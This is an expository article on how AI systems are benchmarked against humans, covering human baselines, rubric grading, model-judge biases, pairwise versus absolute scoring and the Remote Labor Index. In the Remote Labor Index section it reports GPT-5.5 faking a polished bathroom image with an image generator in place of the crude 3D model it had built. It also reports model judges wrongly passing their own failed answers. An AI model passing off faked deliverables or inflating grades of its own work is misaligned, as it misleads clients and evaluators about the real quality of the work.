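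The standard treats weak human effort as a safety problem in its own right. If the baseline is low because the experts were unmotivated, a model may appear more dangerous than it is. A baseline taken from the best of many specialists can just as easily make a dangerous model appear safely below human level.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but no single evaluation came close to meeting that many. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not see from its charts that the model was near expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts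 on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version that required every correct option, while the model had to pick only one.

Documentation is poor outside weapons testing too. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues caution that the missing details don't prove that the original studies were badly run.

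They then measured how much such details matter. People answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks after seeing each image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, with the question shown before the image or only after it. Accuracy was 67% in the hardest condition and 81% in the easiest, and the gap reached 24 points on one benchmark. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat people who saw the question first and had unlimited time with the image.

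The change from 13 to 6 exaggerates the problem for a sensibly run study, because an 80-millisecond glimpse would be an odd baseline for a model that can process the whole image. But even when people had unlimited time, showing them the question first added 5 points, and evaluators could easily leave out that detail. Published baselines can differ by far more. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, while people in the new study reached at most 61%. They saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, which may explain much of the gap.

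### Freezing a baseline or updating it

Evaluators can keep a human baseline fixed or replace it as people and their tools change. A fixed baseline makes results comparable over time. GDPval, for example, can show progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 because both models were compared with the same human deliverables. McCaslin and colleagues prefer human scores partly because these change less than the scores of the latest models. If each new model is compared only with the last, every step may look small while the overall level becomes alarming, which they call "ratcheting".

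If the people in a baseline always use the newest AI, a model could improve a lot and still have the same win rate, because the people it is compared with may also do better. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Some AI companies' safety policies avoid this problem by comparing models with how people worked in a stated year.

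Cost also favours freezing. At $9,123 a run, one new attempt by each of TasteVal's 24 experts would cost about $220,000.

But a frozen human baseline gradually stops representing the people readers have in mind. If most lawyers now draft with AI, a win over a memo that a lawyer wrote unaided in 2025 is weak evidence of whether a client should still hire a lawyer. Freezing a baseline can also preserve a mistake, as it would have with ARC Prize's second-best rule. The test can also change while the baseline stays the same. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes its human scores from earlier studies. One task uses new images that are probably easier than the original photographs, so people would likely score higher on them than the old baseline, and the comparison favors the agents. *CogArena* plans to collect new human data for all ten tasks.

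A safety threshold needs a fixed, dated human baseline, because whether a model has become dangerous doesn't depend on how much its human rivals have improved. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker needs a current baseline, produced with whatever tools the worker would really use. Evaluators who want both can keep the old human work when they collect the new, and compare the same model with each to see how much the baseline has changed.

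## How absolute grading works: rubrics, tests and pass marks

Absolute grading requires someone to write down in advance what good work contains, but it doesn't require other work to compare with the model's. For HealthBench, a medical chatbot test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote these criteria.

### From a physician's criteria to a score

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations with a chatbot, covering 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. The model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for medicine in China. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many.

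Each criterion describes something a reply should do or should avoid, and carries between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, negative points are penalties. The score for one reply is

*Score = points for every criterion the reply meets / sum of the positive points available*

A harmful reply can score below zero. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and cuts the average off at 0 and 1.

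In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot about a two-month-old baby with a fever.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby examined today | +10 | met | met |
| Asks about feeding and alertness | +6 | met | not met |
| Explains why fever is risky at this age | +5 | met | met |
| Avoids medical jargon | +4 | met | not met |
| Gives a drug dose without knowing the baby's weight | −8 | met | not met |
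| **Score** | | 17/25 = 68% | 15/25 = 60% |

Answer A scores higher, although it is the only one that could lead to an overdose. Even the largest penalty, 10 points, would only produce a tie.

The model judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, without the criterion's point value, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. To check the judge, OpenAI compared its verdicts on the consensus criteria with those of physicians. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 replies, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, the same as in OpenAI's test. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge identifies both the criteria that replies meet and the ones they don't; a perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss about 0.5. At 0.71, GPT-4.1 still often disagrees with physicians on single criteria, but it matched them about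 as well as they matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Averaging over thousands of criteria cancels random errors, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is too lenient overall.

In September 2024, physicians could still improve on the answers of current models, but by 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. OpenAI later built HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which a clinician asks the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians.

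The physicians' score of 43.7 means they earned less than half the available points on a deliberately difficult test, not that they gave bad advice more than half the time. About a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. These choices should have hurt the models more than the physicians, so they probably don't explain the models' lead.

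### A tree of requirements

A longer piece of work needs more criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. Each paper's rubric is a tree that starts with a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and branches into narrower ones until each is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

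The judge marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not met. Each higher-level requirement then gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions, and the first has three times the weight of the second. An agent writes and runs the code for the first, which earns half the credit for that contribution, but its results don't match the paper's. It replicates the second completely. The agent's score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5%, even though it failed to reproduce the most important result.

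Starace and colleagues gave credit for code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. They also offered a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full rubric.

An expert took tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. A judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded one for about $66. On attempts that people had already graded, the judge scored an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

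The human baseline comes from eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three of them attempted each paper in a small subset, and Starace and colleagues kept the best attempt. On three papers, these best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. The best of three is a demanding standard, and participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The result also depends on the time limit, because o1 led in the early hours and the humans overtook it only after about a day. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, but the human score is still useful because it shows that experts score far below 100% on this test.

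### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, and a model's reports meet each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average score is 95%, but the chance that a report meets all 20 criteria is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table gives the chance of meeting every criterion for rubrics of different lengths.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 40 criteria |
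|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

To get 95% of its 20-criterion reports completely right, the model would have to meet each criterion about 99.7% of the time.

In practice, failures are correlated. One wrong number in a spreadsheet can cause several criteria to fail, which concentrates the failures in fewer reports and leaves more reports flawless. With 20 criteria and an average of 95%, the share of flawless reports could be anywhere from zero, if every report fails one criterion, to 95%, if the bad reports fail everything. Readers therefore can't tell from an average score how many outputs are completely right.

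*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for a test of questions about professional documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. The mean rubric score is the average share of criteria met. The strict pass rate, which is used to rank the models, is the share of answers that meet every criterion. One question asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, and a footnote changes one company's date enough to remove it from the list. An answer that misses the footnote can be mostly right and still be useless to the person who asked. In July 2026, the best of 17 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a strict pass rate of 30.7%. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) applies the same all-or-nothing rule to questions about spreadsheets.

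Even with a pass mark below 100%, the share of tasks passed can also be much lower than the average score. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea of PaperBench to 93 experiments in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, and counts an experiment as reproduced if the agent scores above 90%. The highest average score among ten agents was 59%, but no agent reproduced more than 13 of the 93 experiments (14%).

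FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, combines partial credit with absolute requirements. Its graders run tests on each code change and apply a rubric with blocking and non-blocking criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version, defines a blocking criterion as one that a project's maintainer would treat as a hard stop. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes get a weighted score. If the dose in the fever example were a blocking criterion, Answer A would fall from 68% to zero and Answer B would keep its 60%. A rule that required answers to meet every criterion would fail both, and so would not distinguish the dangerous answer from the incomplete one.

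Blocking criteria seem the best of these rules when some mistakes are much worse than others, although someone has to decide which mistakes those are. Requiring work to meet every criterion makes sense if nobody will check it before it is used. An average is better for tracking progress on tasks that no model can yet finish.

Strict rules also magnify the judge's errors. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per question. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of criteria at random, perfect answers would lose only 3 points on the mean rubric score but would pass the strict test only about two-thirds of the time.

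### What the criteria miss

A grader who follows a rubric can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives an example from GDPval's public rubrics, for a task for federal grant managers. The rubric checks the document's style and its citations of the regulations, but not whether it works for all types of applicant, which the task asks for. The rubric also requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, although the task makes an exception for conflicts of interest. A deliverable could therefore lose points for following the instructions or get full marks despite ignoring them.

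Grading one criterion at a time makes unlisted faults harder to catch. GDP.pdf gives its judge neither the source document nor a reference answer, to keep each judgment to a single yes-or-no question. The rubrics list some claims that an answer must not make, but if a model invents a lease clause that no criterion mentions, the judge cannot detect the error.

Rubrics can also reward coverage over judgement. An expert often shows skill by leaving things out, but most criteria describe something to include. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), which should reduce the advantage of long answers. But the adjustment can't show whether a physician forgot a point or decided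 the patient didn't need it.

ScholarQA-CS2, a test of systems that write research reports, has a more direct remedy. It measures the share of a report's paragraphs that address the question, as well as how many of the necessary points the report covers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that such systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up.

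### Code that passes its tests

A test program is the most objective kind of absolute grader, but it checks only what its authors thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much this matters. Four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one. They were not told who had written the changes. Of the 296, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

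The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good code often fails a second review. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

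Dividing by 68% gives the right answer if maintainers reject good changes at random and never accept bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the true share of mergeable code is lower than METR's estimate. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes, in which case 68% is too high and the adjusted figures understate the models' performance.

Some of the rejections were for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these. Others were more serious, because the code broke something else or didn't solve the original problem. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be different now. The human changes in the sample averaged about 17 lines, so the study can't show how often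 maintainers would reject large changes. Still, a 60% benchmark score clearly didn't mean a model could finish 60% of such jobs without help.

Tests can also be too strict. Developers usually write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found valid code for only one.

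FrontierCode tries to close the gap between tests and reviews by having maintainers write the rubrics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubrics cover whether the code works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it is clean and follows the project's conventions. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. However, a language model applies the rubrics, so the results depend on its judgement.

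### Model judges and their own work

A model judge can still be biased toward its own answers when a grade is divided into small yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the same prompts and then judge all the answers, including their own. They first used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. On criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models.

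Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer when it was their own. On the coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate for unrelated models. Its errors were still rare, since it judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly. Favoritism may also not be the main cause, because a model that misreads a problem when writing the code may misread it the same way when judging. Either cause makes its score too high. On the text instructions, 11 of the 12 judges favored their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

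HealthBench has no program to check judges' grades, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points. Several judges, however, graded their own answers more harshly than others'. Penalties and criteria about communication were the most susceptible to bias.

A 4-point bias is large enough to change rankings. In OpenAI's results on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.1 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GPT-5.4 as the firm's judge for that benchmark. If OpenAI also used one of its own models as the judge, self-preference alone could account for the lead.

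Self-preference in rubric grading is not a reason to switch to pairwise comparison with model judges, because Pombal and colleagues found significantly more of it when judges compared two answers side by side. This is perhaps because a judge can more easily recognize its own answer next to another model's. Taking a majority vote of several judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias also matters in training, because developers use rubrics to reward models.

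### What only a fixed standard can show

The best argument for absolute grading is that it can show when none of the systems tested is good enough. On 71 of PaperBenchX's 93 experiments, none of the ten agents reached the pass mark. Comparing the agents only with each other would not have revealed this.

Absolute grading also records what went wrong, which gives developers more to act on than a win rate alone, which only shows that a model lost. PaperBenchX divides its criteria into building the scientific model, running it, and showing that the results support the paper's claim. Agents often made good progress on the first two but failed on the third. The maintainers in METR's study gave a reason for each rejection, and GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

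As the ten memos showed, an absolute score doesn't change when the competitors do, but this holds only as long as the tasks and the judge stay the same. Artificial Analysis runs the same 100 GDP.pdf questions with a different judge and a different way of feeding in the documents, and warns against comparing its scores with the originals. An absolute score can also depend on other models if their results are used to choose the tasks. GDP.pdf kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a major error on it, so Garre and colleagues caution that its pass rates don't represent professional document work in general. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 problems in the science benchmark CritPt because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the reduced set.

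## What happens when the same work is graded both ways

In a few studies, people or model judges have graded the same outputs both singly and in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used short chatbot answers. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7. They also compared pairs, choosing the better answer or calling the two equal. The study then converted the scores into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. It repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

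| Scores and comparisons of the same pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for the model. In most of these disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. But when both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time for people and slightly more often for the model.

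Some of this disagreement would occur even if the method stayed the same, because graders are inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table match 63.1% of the time, so switching methods seems to have caused about as much disagreement as switching people. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence that the two methods measure different things. A disagreement that consistently favored one kind of output would be stronger evidence, since random disagreement averages out over many tasks.

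Bansal and colleagues found some sign of this when they ranked systems. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and made two improved versions. Each version generated 64 answers to a request and returned the one that its scoring model rated highest. One version's scoring model was trained on ratings and the other's on comparisons. They tested all the systems against DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new requests.

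When people compared answers side by side, the original Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the version built on ratings 39.2%, and the version built on comparisons 45.1%. When people scored the answers separately, the ratings version improved on the original by 5.0 points and the comparisons version by 4.3. A developer who relied on side-by-side results would have picked the comparisons version, which the separate scores gave no reason to prefer. The evidence isn't strong, since the margin of error on the difference between two such win rates is nearly 6 points, although GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments followed the same pattern.

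The annotators' explanations suggest how this can happen. In one case, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but those scoring each answer separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

### Style, length and position

Tripathi and colleagues, whose model judges rarely declared ties between equally good answers, also tested whether style alone could change a verdict. They took pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench and recorded which one a judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but to keep the facts the same, including any mistakes.

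After the rewrite, the previously losing answer won about 35% of the side-by-side comparisons. When the judge scored the answers separately, the preference flipped in only 9% of cases. The three kinds of rewriting worked about equally well, and none of the four judges differed much from the average.

Some of those flips may be defensible, because a more confident answer to an open question can be more useful. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran another test with formatting instructions that a program can check. In each pair, one answer followed all three instructions and the other broke at least one. When the worse answer was made more assertive, the judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions. When the judges scored the answers separately, they still gave the better one a higher score. So separate scoring wasn't steadier merely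 because it was too coarse to register a change. However, the judges were open models from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by assertiveness.

The evidence for length bias is less clear. Tripathi and colleagues' judges often switched to the wordier answer, but Bansal and colleagues found no sign that people or GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred longer answers when comparing them. The answers in the Bansal study were limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which left little room for padding. Evaluators can correct for length statistically, but only if they know it is a problem.

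Position bias, a preference for whichever output comes first or second, can only occur when the judge sees more than one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured it in *WebDevJudge*, using websites and apps that models had built. They told the judges to ignore the order of the outputs and then swapped it. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict both times on 83% of pairs, favored the second position on 16%, and favored the first on 1%. DeepSeek-V3 favored the first position more often, on 12% of pairs compared with 4% for the second. Pairs that experts had called ties were no more common among the reversals than among the other pairs, so the reversals were not mainly close calls.

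Position bias has little effect on an average if each competitor comes first equally often. In Li and colleagues' tests, swapping the order changed a judge's overall agreement with experts by about 1.5 points at most. The bias affects single verdicts more, and it could badly distort a win rate if the human work always came first. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge every pair in both orders and counted a reversal as a tie. This removes the bias but requires twice as many judgments, and it produces many ties that reflect the judge's inconsistency rather than the quality of the work.

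### Where comparison does better

Li and colleagues found that comparison made model judges more accurate despite the position bias. Experts had compared 654 pairs of websites and apps, and the judges' agreement with them was over 8 percentage points higher, on average, when the judges compared each pair directly than when they graded each item separately. GPT-4.1, the best judge, rose from 60.9% to 70.3%, while human experts reached 84.6%.

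In both conditions, the judges rated the same criteria on the same 1-to-5 scales, and the website with the higher total won. The improvement therefore came from seeing the two websites together, not from an easier question.

*MENLO*, the study of responses in 47 languages, has the same design. Its judges graded each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the grades instead of asking for them. GPT-4.1's preferences matched people's 42% of the time when it graded responses one at a time and 59% when it graded them in pairs. Showing it three graded examples from other tasks helped far less than showing it an ungraded second response to the same request. This suggests that a judge that sees only one response lacks a reference point, and that examples from other tasks are a poor substitute.

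*MENLO* and *WebDevJudge* define success differently from Tripathi and colleagues. In both studies, a judge did well if it agreed with people who had seen the two outputs side by side. If an assertive tone impressed both the people and the judge, the judge would get a better result in these studies but a worse one in Tripathi and colleagues' tests.

The gain from comparison also depends on the kind of absolute grading it is measured against. When Li and colleagues replaced the 1-to-5 scales with rubrics of yes-or-no requirements, judges that graded one piece of work at a time improved a lot.

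| Agreement with experts | Singly, 1-to-5 scales | Singly, yes-or-no rubric | In pairs, 1-to-5 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.1% |

The rubrics closed a little under half of the gap for GPT-4.1 and most of it for DeepSeek-V3. These results probably overstate the rubrics' benefit somewhat, because the experts had used the same rubrics to reach their verdicts. Still, much of pairwise comparison's advantage here came from the vagueness of the absolute scales.

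Rubrics also helped people compare work. Two experts agreed on 65% of pairs without a rubric and 92% with one. Excluding ties, they agreed on 91% and 96%, so the rubric mainly helped them agree on when to call a tie.

### Ranking paintings and scoring them

The cleanest test with human experts is a study of Chinese paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists, five for each of three types of painting, to judge 150 works on qualities such as brush technique and composition. The specialists first rated each painting from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, compared pairs of the same paintings. Unlike most earlier research, the study used the same works, experts and qualities for both methods.

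The experts' rankings of the paintings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Part of this gap comes from the amount of data, since each expert rated a painting once for each quality but compared it with about 24 others. But comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues turned the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared them directly and on 29% when the verdicts came from ratings. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, which may have slightly increased their agreement.

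Ratings did worse partly because the experts used the scale differently. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. They differed this much even though they had all studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again while rating. As with Pollitt's harsh examiners, such differences cancel out in a comparison.

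But the comparisons couldn't show how good the paintings were, or whether the best landscape was better than the best flower painting, so Zhao and colleagues also needed a few ratings. For each type of painting and each quality, they chose up to six paintings on which the experts' scores had agreed closely, and used them to fix the scale. They then converted the comparisons to scores with two statistical methods. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the 1-to-5 scale with the fixed paintings, and 0.28 without them.

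Comparing also took the experts much longer, about 108 hours against about 7 for rating. For each method, Zhao and colleagues checked how closely a smaller panel's ranking matched that of all five experts. Three experts rating came closer (a rank correlation of 0.91) than one expert comparing (0.86), although three experts per type needed only about 4 hours in total and one expert per type needed about 22. These correlations use a different full panel for each method, so they measure stability, not accuracy. Even so, an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to hire more raters than to pay fewer experts to compare.

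### Why both sets of results can be right

Judges notice small differences more easily when they see two outputs side by side, whether or not those differences matter. Suppose two answers deserve 5.1 and 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. A judge who scores them separately in whole numbers gives both a 5, while a judge who sees them together picks the better one. If someone then rewrites the worse answer in a more confident tone, which the judge values at 0.3 points, it seems to be worth 5.4 and wrongly wins the comparison, while the separate scores are both still 5.

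*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) works out how much information a coarse scale loses. In its model, raters can only say yes or no to each item, and each rater has a private pass mark. A rater can tell two items apart only if that mark falls between them. To rank *n* items almost perfectly, the number of raters must grow in proportion to *n*², while the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. Going from 50 items to 100 therefore takes about four times as many raters but only about 2.4 times as many comparisons. The model assumes that everyone agrees on the true order and never makes a mistake, so the loss of information comes entirely from the scale. This loss doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which items are good enough.

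Coarse scoring can't explain everything that Tripathi and colleagues found, though. When their judges scored each answer separately, they distinguished the one that followed instructions from the one that broke them, but an assertive tone misled the same judges when they compared the two. Seeing a second answer therefore seems to change how much weight a judge gives to tone. This may be because a difference in tone is obvious at a glance, while judges have to check each answer against the request to see whether it followed instructions.

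This suggests using pairwise comparison when the outputs differ mainly in the quality being tested, as two drafts from similar models might. Comparison is riskier when one side has a consistent style, as is often the case when models are compared with people. GDPval's graders, for example, could sometimes recognize a model by its em dashes.

### The dispute over translation

Machine translation researchers had an earlier argument about human parity. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached parity with human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the average scores of the machine and human translations, rather than as a 50% win rate. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the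 original, so this was absolute grading, with the human translations' scores as the baseline.

Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They showed professional translators the machine and human versions side by side, either as single sentences or as whole documents. Asked which version better preserved the meaning, the translators chose the machine's sentences 50% of the time and the human ones 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With whole documents, they chose the machine's version 37% of the time and the human one 52%.

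Switching from scoring to comparison did not by itself change the result on meaning. The professionals who compared single sentences reached the same conclusion as the crowd workers who had scored them. The professionals preferred the human translations on meaning only when they could see more text. A name that changes spelling halfway through an article, or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, can look correct in a sentence on its own.

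The results for fluency are harder to interpret. The professionals preferred the human version even for single sentences, by 51% to 32%. The cause could be the side-by-side view, the use of professionals instead of crowd workers, or the separate question about fluency, which the Microsoft team had not asked. Läubli and colleagues also didn't have anyone score whole documents one at a time, so their study can't show whether absolute grading would also have favored the human translations. Zhao and colleagues cite a later translation study in which annotators agreed more when they viewed translations side by side than when they marked errors in single translations. That fits the results for paintings, but greater agreement doesn't show which translation the annotators would prefer.

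### A client's standard and a harder set of tasks

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, grades whole projects by a rule that mixes comparison with an absolute standard. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, such as a 3D model of a ring, an animated advertisement or a floor plan. A reviewer sees the AI system's deliverable beside the professional's and decides whether the AI's satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work meets this standard, by majority vote of three reviewers.

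The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Less than eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on the 218 projects the evaluators had finished before the US government restricted access to the model.

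The increase can't all be attributed to better models, because the testing conditions also improved. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50 for the newer models, or $150 for Fable 5, and they had up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticized each of their drafts as a demanding client would.

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but had an automation rate of 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests count a tie with the professional as a success, but the Remote Labor Index also requires the client to accept the work. If that requirement alone explained the gap, clients would have to reject about 93% of the GDPval deliverables that professionals had judged at least as good as a colleague's. That is hard to believe, so differences between the tasks must account for nearly all of the 79-point gap.

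Grading work only on whether a client would accept it, without comparing it to a human deliverable, could even raise a model's score, since close to half of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was usable. No one has applied both tests' rules to the same deliverables, so the split can't be exact.

The reasons for failure also suggest that the tasks explain the difference in results. Scale Labs analyzed failed projects and found that 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some had more than one fault. Projects with these faults would also lose under GDPval's rule.

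The projects take professionals 29 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but their length doesn't seem to explain their difficulty. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. The kind of work probably matters more. Many projects require an agent to operate software for 3D design, video or audio, while the early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are closer to GDPval's office tasks.

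Scale Labs also has reviewers compare the AI systems' deliverables with each other. Newer models consistently ranked above older ones, even though nearly all of them failed nearly every project. A developer could therefore see steady progress in the comparisons long before the automation rate rose.

The reviewers' reported agreement of 94.4% is weak evidence that they graded consistently, since two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

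An automated judge ranked AI models much as human reviewers did, but it accepted more of the newer models' work. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened both the AI system's deliverable and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the AI system's work. It set the agent's threshold so that its acceptance rate on earlier models matched the human reviewers' 3.3%. On newer models, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. Its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model. The agent became more lenient as the models' work became more convincing, even though it had the professional's work for comparison.

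*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval would not mean a model could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Epoch AI, which employs Brand and Burnham, has since tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% on the rubrics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that their successors and four other models all fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

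## Why A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A

Comparing every pair of models takes a lot of work, so evaluations often compare each model with a single baseline and rank the models by win rate. This shortcut assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. If C beats A instead, the preferences are intransitive, and the three results form a cycle that no ranking can fit.

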